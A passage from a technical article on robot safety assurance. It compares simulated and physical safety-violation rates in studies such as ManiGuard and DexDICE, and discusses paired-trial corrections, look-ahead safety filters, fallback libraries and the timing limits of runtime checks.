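An older project shows how much we can conclude from a clean test record. In *A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics* (2021), Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues, a team from the universities of Sheffield, York and Bremen, built a digital twin (a simulated copy that can exchange data with the real machine) of a welding cell at a British factory. A worker hands parts to a robot across a table, and the robot takes them to a spot welder. A laser scanner and a light barrier detect the worker.

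The team was testing a safety controller with fixed rules, which stops or slows the machines when the worker comes too close. Software had generated the controller from a mathematical model that the team had already checked, and the team wanted to see whether the controller still worked when connected to simulated sensors and machines. In each simulated run, a worker walked past five points and waited at each for a random time, so that the interruption came at different stages of the weld. Software recorded the messages to and from the safety controller and checked them against rules written in temporal logic. One rule was that the controller must respond to every hazard.

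None of the 100 30-second rollouts broke a rule, and the whole test took less than two hours on an ordinary laptop. The team also checked coverage, meaning which situations came up in the rollouts. The rollouts included every state of each sensor and an interruption at every stage of the work. Coverage matters because 100 rollouts in which the worker never enters the cell would also break no rules. However, the team checked each sensor's states separately, not in every combination.

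The team wanted to support the claim that "operator harm is highly unlikely". If the rollouts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is 3% per rollout. The 100 rollouts total 50 minutes, so the hourly bound is 3.6 violations, which is too high to be useful. The test was much more useful for finding software mistakes than for showing that harm is rare, and the team used it to find and fix problems during development. The result also assumed a single worker. The team ran extra tests with two people entering the cell, a situation the safety controller wasn't designed for.

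### Screening controllers before trials on a robot

Researchers can also use simulation to decide which controllers are fit to try on a real machine. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, did this with a wheeled robot that had to drive past two obstacles to a goal. Their method learns from ten fast but possibly unsafe human demonstrations, ten slow and safe ones, and 94 other recordings. They compared it with four other methods that learned from the same recordings.

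Their simple two-dimensional simulator had the same layout as the real test area. The robot's speed approached the commanded speed gradually, at a rate fitted to recordings of a person driving it. For each method, they trained the controller five times with different random numbers and ran each version 50 times, for a total of 250 rollouts per method. They varied the starting position by up to 0.20 m and the starting angle by up to 0.20 rad (11°). A rollout ended at the goal, at a collision or after 50 s. They then tested one controller from each method in ten trials on the real robot.

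The 250 rollouts come from five different controllers, with 50 rollouts each, so only 50 tested the controller running on the robot. Even if all 50 were clean, the upper bound on that controller's failure rate would be 5.8%.

In the real trials, the *DexDICE* controller reached the goal all ten times and never came within the safety limit of 0.65 m from an obstacle. With no failures in ten trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26%. The weakest of the other controllers had been through the same screening in simulation, but it reached the goal only six times, was too close to an obstacle 6.4% of the time, and hit obstacles. The screening protocol required "safe and sensible behavior" but set no numerical pass mark, so either the simulator didn't reproduce the collisions or the researchers let the controller through despite them.

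## Finding out how well simulated results predict the physical robot

Engineers have to run the same controllers in simulation and on the robot, then compare the results, to find out how far to trust simulated screening like that of Seo and colleagues. How closely the results must match depends on the decision. Engineers choosing the best controller only need a simulation that ranks the controllers correctly. The simulation has to predict the success rate accurately if they want to promise a customer a certain output, and the violation rate if they want to let the robot work next to a person.

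Suppose engineers test three versions of the bench controller many times each:

| Version | Success, simulated | Success, physical | Violations, simulated | Violations, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 0.1% | 2% |
| B | 95% | 88% | 0.2% | 1% |
| C | 98% | 94% | 0.3% | 3% |

The simulation ranks the versions correctly by success rate, but it overestimates those rates by 4 to 10 percentage points. It underestimates violation rates by less than 3 percentage points, but the physical robot's rates are 5 to 20 times the simulated ones. It also wrongly ranks B as less safe than A.

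Researchers usually summarise the agreement with the Pearson correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the simulated and physical rates for one controller or test condition, and the bars mark averages. $r$ is close to 1 if the conditions with above-average rates in simulation also have above-average rates on the robot, and close to 0 if the two rates are unrelated. In the table, $r$ is above 0.99 for success and 0.5 for violations. The formula uses only differences from the average, so a simulation whose violation rates were all a tenth of the real ones would still give $r = 1$.

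Some studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly the simulation misranks controllers. For each controller, researchers find the largest real difference in success between it and any controller that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it. They then average these differences, so swapping two nearly equal controllers adds little to the result. If the simulation had swapped A and B, the result would be (8 + 8 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 5 points.

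A simulation can predict the physical robot's successes well and still predict its safety violations poorly. Success usually depends on where the part ends up, but a violation can be a brief contact on the way, and a slight error in simulated friction or stiffness can decide whether that contact happens. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a false assumption about safety may carry over from simulation along with a controller's success.

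### Matched trials in ManiGuard

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *ManiGuard*, a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks for a Franka arm. The tasks come in six families:

- taking an object from a crowded table without toppling or dropping anything
- putting an object into a drawer under the same rule
- moving stacked tableware and boxes, also under that rule
- putting the lid on a container before carrying it
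- closing a jar before lifting it
- wiping a dirty container before pouring food into it, without touching or dropping the food

Each task also has four altered versions, which change the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the objects' positions or the room.

The safety rules are separate from the goal, so a robot can reach the goal while breaking a rule, or miss it without breaking any. The rules are written in temporal logic, and a monitor checks them at every step against the simulator's record of positions and contacts, without using a neural network as a judge. The monitor never intervenes, so the rollout continues after a violation. It ignores violations that occur before the robot first touches a task object, because those reflect the starting scene.

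The team fine-tuned four large robot models on safe demonstrations of these tasks. Depending on the model, 6% to 21% of successful simulated rollouts broke a safety rule. π0 and π0.5 both succeeded about 32% of the time, but π0 broke a rule in 24% of its rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%. A low violation rate can also mean the robot did very little. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 broke a rule in 22% of rollouts, but it touched a task object in only 41% of them. It broke a rule in 54% of the rollouts where it did touch one.

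For the physical comparison, the team chose one crowded-table task and one drawer task and built a similar real scene for each. They shortened the drawer task to end once the drawer was open and its path was clear. They tested π0, π0.5 and a third model, GR00T N1.6, in the original scenes and in scenes with a recoloured target or moved objects. Each of the twelve combinations of model, task and scene type had 30 simulated and 30 physical rollouts. The totals below are sums of the published counts.

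| Measure | Correlation over the twelve cells | Simulated rollouts (of 360) | Physical rollouts (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 | 131 | 134 |
| Success without a violation | 0.88 | 127 | 102 |
| Any violation | 0.09 | 46 | 123 |

Simulation predicted the total number of successes almost exactly, with 131 successful rollouts compared with 134 on the real arm. But violations were nearly three times as common on the real arm, and the simulated violation rate in a cell barely helped predict the physical rate. Among the successful rollouts, 4 broke a rule in simulation, compared with 32 on the real arm.

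The breakdown by scene is more worrying:

| Task and scene | Simulated violations (of 90) | Physical violations (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, original | 0 | 4 |
| Crowded table, altered | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, original | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, altered | 19 | 37 |

Altering the scenes raised the total number of violations from 33 to 90 on the physical robot but lowered it from 27 to 19 in simulation. An engineer who had only the simulation would have concluded that the changes made the robot slightly safer. An engineer who counted only successes on the physical robot would have missed the problem too. On the real crowded table, the models succeeded 50 times in the original scene and 49 times in the altered ones, while violations rose from 4 to 53.

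The simulation was also poor at ranking the models by violation rate. In the altered drawer scenes, GR00T had the most violations in simulation (9 of 30) and the fewest on the robot (4 of 30), while π0.5 had the fewest in simulation (4) and the most on the robot (19). However, ranking the three models by success without a violation gave the same order in simulation and on the robot, for both tasks and both kinds of scene.

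The same kinds of unsafe behaviour occurred in simulation and on the real arm. In both settings, for example, GR00T sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer. A violation found in simulation is therefore still worth fixing, even if its frequency there poorly predicts its frequency on the physical robot.

### What could explain the 0.09

Part of the explanation is that the simulation produced too few violations to show much correlation. Six of the twelve cells had a simulated rate of zero. In the other six, the drawer cells, the simulated counts ranged only from 4 to 12 out of 30, and chance alone could produce most of that spread. But the physical counts in those six cells ranged from 4 to 21, which is far too wide for chance. So the violation rate did differ between conditions on the robot, and the simulation didn't reproduce those differences.

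The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only twelve cells. By the usual approximation, the measured correlation of 0.09 for violations is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6. For task success, the range is about 0.7 to 0.97. Simulated results may therefore predict violations somewhat, but probably not as well as they predict success.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately. If a glass stands 1 cm closer to the arm's path, a near miss can become a collision without any change in whether the arm reaches its target. The mismatch could therefore explain much of the result, but only if it affected safety far more than success. Simulated and real success agreed well even within each task, with correlations of 0.87 for the crowded table and 0.92 for the drawer, calculated from the same counts.

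Another difference is that a program detected violations in simulation, while the person running the experiment judged them on the real robot. That person might have been stricter, for example by counting a wobble that the program would have ignored. But a stricter judge should also have found many violations in the original crowded-table scene, and there were only 4 in 90 rollouts. *OopsieVerse* (2026) also had to use different measures in simulation and on the real robot. Its simulator keeps a damage score for objects, but no sensor on the real robot can measure it, so the researchers looked for visible breakage, spills and unsafe contact instead.

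The simulator's contact physics may also be wrong, and the published counts aren't enough to separate the effect of that from the effect of the mismatch in the scenes. A better experiment would track the real objects with motion-capture cameras, copy their exact positions into the simulation and run the same monitor on both sets of data.

Running more simulations wouldn't have revealed the problem. In the full benchmark, the three models had no violations in 2,475 simulated crowded-table rollouts across 55 tasks. If those rollouts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the simulated violation rate would be about 0.12%. On the real crowded table, the rate was 32% (57 of 180).

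### Studies that found strong agreement on performance

Several other studies found that simulation predicts performance well. They don't contradict *ManiGuard*, because none of them compared violation rates.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* tested four kinds of controller at several stages of training, both in the phone-scanned simulated scenes and on a real arm, using the same 16 to 27 starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.94 for packing a plush toy, 0.90 for threading a rope through a clip and 0.92 for pushing a T-shaped block. With IsaacLab, a widely used physics simulator, the correlation was only 0.24 for the rope and 0.65 for the block.

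The errors that mattered most depended on the task. The correlation for the block fell to 0.53 without a correction for the colour difference between the phone and the robot's cameras, but changing the block's friction had little effect. For the toy, a cruder model of its stiffness did more harm than the wrong colours. Even with both corrections, simulated and real success rates sometimes differed, though they followed the same trend.

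*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned video model instead of a physics engine. The team trained the model on about 600 recordings per task, which took one person around six hours to collect. They then compared four kinds of controller on four tasks, from 20 matched starting positions per task. Scores included partial credit, such as for the number of clips a rope passed through. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the four tasks.

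In the largest comparison, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 physical trials, using eight versions of a controller and five tasks. Each simulated rollout lasted 8 seconds, and people watched the generated video to decide whether the robot had succeeded. The model ranked the controllers accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would reduce a controller's performance most. Extra objects on the table had the smallest effect, a new background had a larger one, and an unfamiliar target object had the largest. For these changes, the correlation between predicted and physical results was 0.86.

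With one video model's success rates too low and another's mostly a little too high, there is no standard correction to apply.

The Gemini Robotics Team looked for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into the starting images and running the controller in the video model. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block next to it. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still inside. The team then staged these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. Like other failure searches, this method finds hazards but doesn't measure how often they occur. The team also says the video model still has trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one generated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

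Learned models may be particularly weak at predicting failure. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper overshoot or release too early. They ran the altered actions to see which failed, then compared the outcomes with the models' predictions. On 484 failed sequences from one group of simulated tasks, a model trained on the standard data predicted success 80% of the time. Retraining on examples of such failures reduced this to 30–43%, depending on the training run.

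In a separate test on a real arm, another model's predicted images looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failed sequences. Retraining on failures reduced this to 10 or 12, depending on the run. The researchers warn that a model can also improve on this measure by predicting failure more often for all sequences. In the simulated test, the retrained model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successful sequences, up from 31% before retraining. These experiments measured task failures, but a video model with the same bias towards good outcomes would also make a robot look safer than it is.

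### Correcting simulated runs with paired trials

If engineers can't trust the simulated rate, they can measure its error on a small sample. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials in pairs, once on the robot and once in simulation from the same starting situation. They then use the average difference to correct a much larger number of simulated runs:

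$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - s_i)$$

For violations, $s$ is 1 if the simulated run breaks a limit and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is defined the same way for the physical trial. $N$ is the number of additional simulated runs and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the simulated rate is always 3 percentage points too low, the second term adds those 3 points back.

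How much this helps depends on whether the violations happen in the same pairs. Suppose engineers run 40 pairs at the bench, the physical arm breaks a limit in 4 of them, and they add 2,000 simulated runs. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | Poor match | Close match |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated violations in the 40 pairs | 2 | 3 |
| Pairs where both runs break a limit | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs that disagree | 4 | 1 |
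| Violation rate in the 2,000 simulated runs | 5% | 7.5% |
| Average correction | +5 points | +2.5 points |
| Corrected estimate | 10% ± 10 points | 10% ± 5 points |

The margins are approximate 95% margins:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the differences within pairs and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of the simulated results. The 40 physical trials alone give 10% ± 9 points, so with a poor match the simulation adds nothing. Its variance within pairs is 0.0975, slightly more than the 0.09 of the physical results themselves. With a close match, the variance falls to about 0.024. Reaching ± 5 points without simulation would take about 140 physical trials.

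In the close match, increasing the simulated runs from 2,000 to 200,000 would only reduce the margin from 5.0 to 4.8 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs. The margins are also rough because there are so few violations. An exact calculation for 4 violations in 40 gives a range of about 3% to 24%, and the margin in the close match depends on a single pair that disagrees. Badithela and colleagues use a method that stays valid for small samples.

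A simulation like the one for *ManiGuard*'s crowded table wouldn't help at all, because when every simulated run is free of violations, the first term is zero and the correction equals the physical violation rate.

Badithela and colleagues tried their method on pick-and-place tasks with about 120 real objects, scoring how much of the task the arm completed. Using 60 pairs of simulated and physical scores at a time, they needed over 25% fewer physical trials for one controller, whose paired scores had a correlation of 0.72. For π0, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When they left out the most difficult of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulated scores distinguished difficult positions from easy ones but didn't predict which attempts would go wrong among the easy ones. A high correlation can therefore depend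 on including some very difficult cases, whereas a well-designed controller's violations should be rare exceptions among easy cases.

The method also assumes that the pairs and the additional runs come from the same mix of situations. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, that retraining the controller would probably require recalculating the correction. *X4Val* (2026) proposes training a network to predict real results from whatever data exist, including unpaired data such as physical trials of earlier controller versions. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) instead uses results from a system that is easier to run, such as a simulation, to choose which scenarios to test on the real one.

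Engineers can learn more from each pair by comparing measurements instead of pass/fail results. Suppose the bench copy predicts that the hand stops within 100 mm from full speed, and ten physical stops average 112 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The reality gap is 12 mm, give or take 3 mm. The real arm brakes at about 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², so the separation formula requires 0.85 m instead of 0.80 m. If the engineers had recorded only whether the arm stopped before a test dummy reached it, all ten trials might have passed, because the formula's 0.12 m allowance could have been large enough to cover the shortfall.

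### Are cheaper verdicts less credible?

Wan and colleagues reviewed about 150 methods for judging what a robot does, and they argue that more available verdicts are less credible. They call a verdict more available if it takes fewer resources, comes earlier in a rollout or can be repeated more often. They call it more credible if a high score is stronger evidence about the task. They find this pattern across four sources of verdicts: people, written rules, trained networks, and signals that a model already computes about itself, such as its uncertainty.

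Some of the results above fit this pattern. *ManiGuard*'s simulated rollouts were easy to repeat by the thousand, but only physical trials with a human judge revealed the violations on the crowded table. The video models that Xu and colleagues tested can assess an action before the robot moves, but they often predicted success for actions that failed. Wan and colleagues report that one trained judge was eight percentage points less accurate on generated videos than on recordings of real robots.

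But the resources used can't explain why the correlation between simulated and real results in *ManiGuard* was 0.91 for success and only 0.09 for the violation rate, because both come from the same rollouts. The credibility of a simulated result therefore depends on what is being measured as well as on how it is evaluated. An evaluation that uses few resources can also become more credible without needing many more. The colour correction for the T-shaped block raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.92, and engineers have to set it up only once.

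The judge and the simulated world can also fail separately. *ManiGuard*'s monitor applies its rules exactly, but to simulated objects that may not fall as real ones do. The human judge is less consistent but watches the real objects. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that written rules are credible only where the physical assumptions behind them hold. Their evidence for the trade-off is a pattern across published methods, which they did not all measure on one scale. The pattern partly reflects how seldom researchers have checked the judges that need the fewest resources, and those judges may still be accurate. Most of the comparisons here used verdicts on complete rollouts, so they provide little evidence about early verdicts.

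For the bench, engineers could reasonably choose between controller versions by their simulated success rates once a few physical trials have confirmed the ranking. To estimate how often the arm presses too hard or comes too close, they would need physical trials with a dummy hand that measures force. They could add simulated runs to that estimate only if the simulated and physical violations occurred in the same pairs of runs.

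## Running the simulated copy while the robot works

A simulated copy can also check instructions while the robot works. This is easier than predicting a violation rate, because the copy restarts from fresh measurements at every instruction, so its errors have only about a second to grow. If the bench copy predicts a stop within 100 mm and the real arm needs 112 mm, a margin of a few centimetres covers the difference. The copy must finish its forecast before the instruction is due.

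### The look-ahead cycle

The look-ahead works like the fallback switching described earlier, but uses the full copy of the arm, the parts and the fixture. The software copies the latest estimated state into the simulation and runs it forward to when the proposed instruction will take effect. It then simulates the instruction followed by the fallback, checks every simulated moment against the safety limits, and sends, alters or replaces the instruction.

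Suppose the last image shows the hand 0.5 m from the fixture, approaching at 1.0 m/s. The hand has moved 0.1 m since then, so the simulation starts at 0.4 m. Another 0.1 s at that speed takes the hand to 0.3 m, and braking takes it to 0.2 m, which is the limit, so the instruction passes. If the controller proposes the same speed again, the simulated hand stops only 0.1 m from the fixture, so the software brakes instead. If the software didn't move the state forward first, it would start the simulation at 0.5 m and brake one instruction too late.

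A robot can also check the risk of its actions without running a simulation. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, trained a network to estimate the risk of each action. The robot carries out low-risk actions, slightly corrects moderate-risk ones and switches to a recovery controller when the risk is high. On a simulated Franka arm reaching past an obstacle, this reduced the collision rate from 70% to zero in 100 runs. In two simulated mazes, it only reduced the rate from 59% to 29% and from 65% to 41%.

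### A copy that only raises an alarm

The copy can instead run beside the robot without checking instructions in advance. Software compares each of the copy's forecasts with the measurement that follows and raises an alarm if they differ too much. This can't block a bad instruction, because there is nothing to compare until the arm has moved. But it can reveal a worn brake, an unexpected contact or a part that is heavier than the model assumes, any of which would also make the look-ahead unreliable. The bench would benefit from using both the look-ahead and this monitoring.

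The alarm needs a threshold. Suppose that in normal work the copy's forecast of the hand's position 0.1 s ahead differs from the encoder measurement with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. At 10 comparisons a second over an eight-hour shift, three possible rules would give these results:

| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm per comparison | False alarms per shift |
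|---|---|---|
| One difference above 6 mm | 0.27% | About 780 |
| One difference above 8 mm | 0.0063% | About 18 |
| Two differences in a row above 6 mm | 0.00073% | About 2 |

Waiting for two differences in a row delays the alarm by 0.1 s but allows a lower threshold with fewer false alarms. The calculation assumes that successive errors are independent. If the modelled friction is slightly wrong, the errors will be in the same direction for seconds at a time, and the real false-alarm rate will be higher than calculated. Engineers should therefore count the alarms on recordings of normal shifts before they rely on the threshold.

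The length of the comparison also affects which faults the alarm detects. With the heavy part from the earlier examples, the arm brakes at 3.75 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². After 0.1 s of braking, the hand is only 6 mm from where the copy predicted, a difference the alarm would often miss. If the copy runs for 0.2 s without a new measurement, the difference grows to 25 mm. Ordinary forecasting errors grow as well, so the longer comparison needs its own threshold. By the time this alarm sounds, the arm is already stopping too slowly, but the software can limit the arm's speed to 0.25 m/s before the next approach.

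### Why the next second isn't enough

As with fallback switching, the look-ahead should allow an instruction only if a fallback controller can still bring the robot to a safe state afterwards, such as standing still well away from the fixture, without breaking a limit on the way. Checking only that nothing goes wrong in the next second is a weaker test, and it can fail to keep the robot safe even if the software repeats it ten times a second.

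Suppose the hand has to move slowly near the fixture, at 0.2 m/s, to avoid knocking over parts. It enters the 0.2 m zone around the fixture 2.2 s before the clamps start to close. A check that covers only the next second finds no problem until 1.2 s after the hand enters, when the clamps' closing first falls within that second. The hand then needs 1.2 s to get out, as long as it took to get in, but has only 1.0 s left, so the violation is unavoidable even though every instruction passed the check.

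With the stronger condition, the software also simulates the withdrawal. It turns the hand back after 1.1 s, and the hand leaves the zone just in time. A two-second check would also have worked here, but it would be too short for a withdrawal that takes three seconds. The condition can shorten the simulation when the fallback is full braking, because one instruction and a stop take 0.3 s, and the software can stop simulating once the arm is at rest away from the fixture.

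### Simulating several fallbacks at once

Stopping isn't always safe, however. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulated a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, with stretchers filling the whole width and coming towards it at 3.0 m/s. The robot is in their way if it stops, and they catch up if it retreats along the corridor at its top speed of 2.85 m/s, so it has to turn into a room.

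Their filter simulates a whole library of fallback controllers in parallel. For the corridor, these include stopping, reversing, moving off in 12 directions and entering nearby rooms. For each fallback $i$, the filter finds the smallest safety margin over a look-ahead time $T$:

$$H_i(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} h\bigl(x_i(\tau)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i(\tau)$ is the simulated state after $\tau$ seconds and $h$ is the margin in that state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter then works as follows:

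1. It discards every fallback whose margin $H_i$ is not above zero.
2. For each of the others, it works out which instructions keep $H_i$ from shrinking too fast, using the barrier rule described earlier.
3. It picks the fallback that leaves the widest range of instructions.
4. It sends the instruction in that range that is closest to the controller's proposal.

The robot normally keeps the chosen fallback available without carrying it out. If no fallback passes, the robot carries out the one with the largest margin, though it may not work.

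The full method, which picks the widest range, got through the corridor in 86 of 100 cases. A version that instead picked the fallback that required the smallest change to the proposal got through in 1 of 100. Kim and colleagues suggest that the smallest change often means carrying on along the corridor until it is too late to turn off.

| Simulated test, 100 runs each | Failures, best method with one fallback | Failures, library | Mean computing time |
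|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in hospital corridor | 86 | 14 | 8.0 ms |
| Car on black ice | 14 | 0 | 5.9 ms |
| Drone in warehouse, simplified physics | 68 | 0 | 23.4 ms |
| Drone among 48 moving obstacles | 1 | 0 | 2.5 ms |

These times are for a laptop. On the ice, where the tyres had a quarter of their normal grip, methods that could only brake failed in 62% to 78% of runs. The library also contained lane changes, and the method that used it had no failures. Another method with several fallbacks also had no failures, but it solved a separate optimisation problem for each fallback and took 494 ms.

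A positive margin shows only that the robot will stay within its limits for the next $T$ seconds if it switches to that fallback now and the model is right. It doesn't show that the robot will have a fallback at the next step. Kim and colleagues prove that a fallback available at one step remains available at the next, assuming that every fallback ends in a set of states where it can keep the robot safe forever and that every $H_i$ is a valid barrier function. The proof also assumes that the robot starts with a positive margin and that neither its dynamics nor its surroundings change. Most of their tests deliberately changed the conditions during the run, so the low failure rates are experimental results that the proof doesn't cover.

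They also prove when a library is large enough. Suppose some manoeuvre would clear every obstacle by 0.1 m. The library is certain to contain a safe fallback if every possible manoeuvre has a match in the library that stays less than 0.1 m from it. Tight spaces therefore need larger libraries. In the warehouse, a library with four flight directions failed in 8 of 100 runs. A library with 64 directions never failed, and the mean computing time rose only from 13.5 to 23.4 ms.

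In the first of two hardware tests, a small wheeled rover drove between the corners of a 4 by 3 m area for three minutes while three people walked through it. The filter simulated 50 fallbacks for 3 s ahead and was set to send 20 commands a second. In the second test, a quadrotor drone made two flights, one among 10 moving obstacles and the other among 12. With 20 fallbacks and a 1.5 s look-ahead, each check took about 32 ms on the drone's own computer, and the drone reached 11 waypoints in each flight. These tests show that the method can run in real time on a robot. They provide little evidence about sensing, because a motion-capture system supplied the positions of the rover, the people and the drone, and the drone's obstacles existed only in software.

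### Predicting images instead of physics

A physics simulation needs a model of every object. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using part of the controller's own network to predict camera images. The controller proposes 16 commands at a time, about a second of movement in simulation. The network predicts a low-resolution image of what each camera will show at the end of that movement. A small separate network called Safe-Guard then scores the risk from the current images, the predicted ones, the robot's state and the commands. If the score is too high, the robot backs away and the controller proposes different commands. Safe-Guard was trained on about 25,000 short recordings, labelled by physical events such as a collision or a dropped object.

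The researchers retrained Safe-Guard with future images from different sources to find out what the prediction contributes. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements accepted.

| Source of the future images | Time per candidate | 300 test questions | Controller's own proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, current images only | 0 ms | 92.0% | 80.2% |
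| Controller's own network | 29 ms | 95.7% | 85.3% |
| The larger video model that trained it | 640 ms | 96.8% | 87.2% |
| The simulator's true outcome | Not given | 97.9% | 89.9% |

The last row is an upper limit, because nearly all the tests took place in simulation and those images show exactly what would happen. Even with those images, Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy on the controller's own proposals was only about 90%, so better prediction alone wouldn't remove the remaining errors. Prediction helped most with objects that slip or fall, where balanced accuracy rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. The gain was smaller for unwanted contacts, from 88.4% to 91.0%, probably because the commands alone often show that the arm will hit something.

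In 400 simulated runs, Safe-Guard reduced the number with a hazardous event from 108 to 39. The researchers then replayed every proposed movement. Safe-Guard had rejected 146 of the 178 hazardous ones, but also 520 of the 9,758 safe ones, so nearly four in five rejections were unnecessary. On a real UR7e arm, hazards in staged scenes fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. The success rate on ordinary tasks was 74.0% with the check and 75.5% without it.

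Of the 39 hazardous runs that remained, 12 had the same cause as the clamp example. The robot completed a movement that Safe-Guard had accepted, and the hazard occurred after the 0.96 s that the check covered. Holding still at that point didn't prevent it. Even a detector that judged the movement itself perfectly would have missed these cases.

### Two ways to limit what the prediction decides

Zhong, Liu and Wang, who work for a robotics company, use a learned prediction to rank a robot's possible movements but not to approve them (*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, 2026). Their network predicts up to 2 s ahead for 16 candidate movements and estimates each one's progress and risk. A separate shield with no learned parts rejects any candidate that breaks one of eight fixed rules. One rule requires that the robot can still brake safely after the part of the movement it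 will carry out. The robot then takes the best-ranked candidate that remains, so a bad prediction can lead to a poor choice but can't override the shield.

They tested this only in simulation, with 600 runs per version.

| Version | Task success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 54% | 18% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% |
| With learned ranking | 59% | 9% |
| With both | 62% | 3% |

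Most of the reduction in collisions came from the shield, and the further drop from 4% to 3% could be due to chance. The ranking mainly improved task success. The researchers point out that the three-point gain in success over ranking alone isn't statistically significant either.

"Calibrated" in their title means that movements with a predicted collision risk of 70% should collide about 70% of the time. Training for this reduced the average mismatch between predicted risk and collision rate from 0.14 to 0.04, and hardly changed how well the network distinguished risky movements from safe ones. Without calibration, a threshold such as "reject anything above 20%" has no clear meaning. The calibrated network still missed 14% of collisions in the prediction tests.

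In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) did their simulation in advance. They made a copy of a Franka arm's workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, and ran about 500 disturbed rollouts per task in it. From these, a network learned to score each action by the worst moment likely to follow it. The score depends on whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. While the real arm works, the copy mirrors the scene, updating the positions of objects 10 times a second, but doesn't simulate physics ahead of the robot. If an action's score is negative, the software takes up to ten small steps to adjust the action, stopping sooner if the score is no longer negative.

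In 50 real trials per condition, success rose from 20–25% to 100% on two tasks, picking up a sweet and placing an object in a bowl. (A success rate of 25.0% isn't possible in exactly 50 trials, but the improvement is too large for that to matter.) The objects were within 5 cm and 30° of their usual positions, and beyond that range the score became unreliable. "Safe" here means likely to finish the task, and none of the three criteria measures the distance to a person or the force on one.

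### Fitting the check into 100 ms

At the bench, checking three candidates at 29 ms each takes 87 ms of the 100 ms between instructions. At full speed, the hand moves 0.087 m in that time. The simulated copy must therefore start from where the hand will be when the check ends, and the arm must start braking up to 0.087 m earlier than it would without the check.

Safe-Guard uses most of the remaining 13 ms, because it needs another 3 ms per candidate to convert and score the images, which brings the total to 96 ms. The controller in *WAtcher* takes 92 ms to propose a movement, so proposing and checking one after the other would take at least 188 ms. Separate processors could overlap the two steps and maintain 10 instructions a second, but each instruction would still depend on an image at least 188 ms old, and the hand can move 0.19 m in that time.

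| Check | Computing time | Hand travel at 1.0 m/s | Within 100 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shield of Zhong and colleagues | 14 ms | 1.4 cm | Yes |
| Library of 20 fallbacks on the drone | 32 ms | 3.2 cm | Yes |
| One candidate with Safe-Guard | 32 ms | 3.2 cm | Yes |
| Three candidates with Safe-Guard | 96 ms | 9.6 cm | Barely |
| Full decision with 16 candidates on the robot, Zhong and colleagues | 590 ms | 59 cm | No |
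| One prediction by the larger video model | 640 ms | 64 cm | No |

The times come from different computers, and Safe-Guard's are for a powerful workstation graphics card, so they give only a rough idea of what a particular robot could run. Six instructions would fall due during a 640 ms prediction, so a model that slow can't check individual instructions at this rate, though it could help choose between two ways of doing a task before the arm starts moving.

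Average times also don't show how often results are late. Half of the full decisions on the robot took longer than 590 ms, and one in a hundred took longer than 870 ms. At 10 checks a second, if one check in 1,000 misses its deadline, 36 are late every hour. Late results don't affect the 0.80 m distance, because the safety-rated scanner stops the arm without waiting for the copy.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

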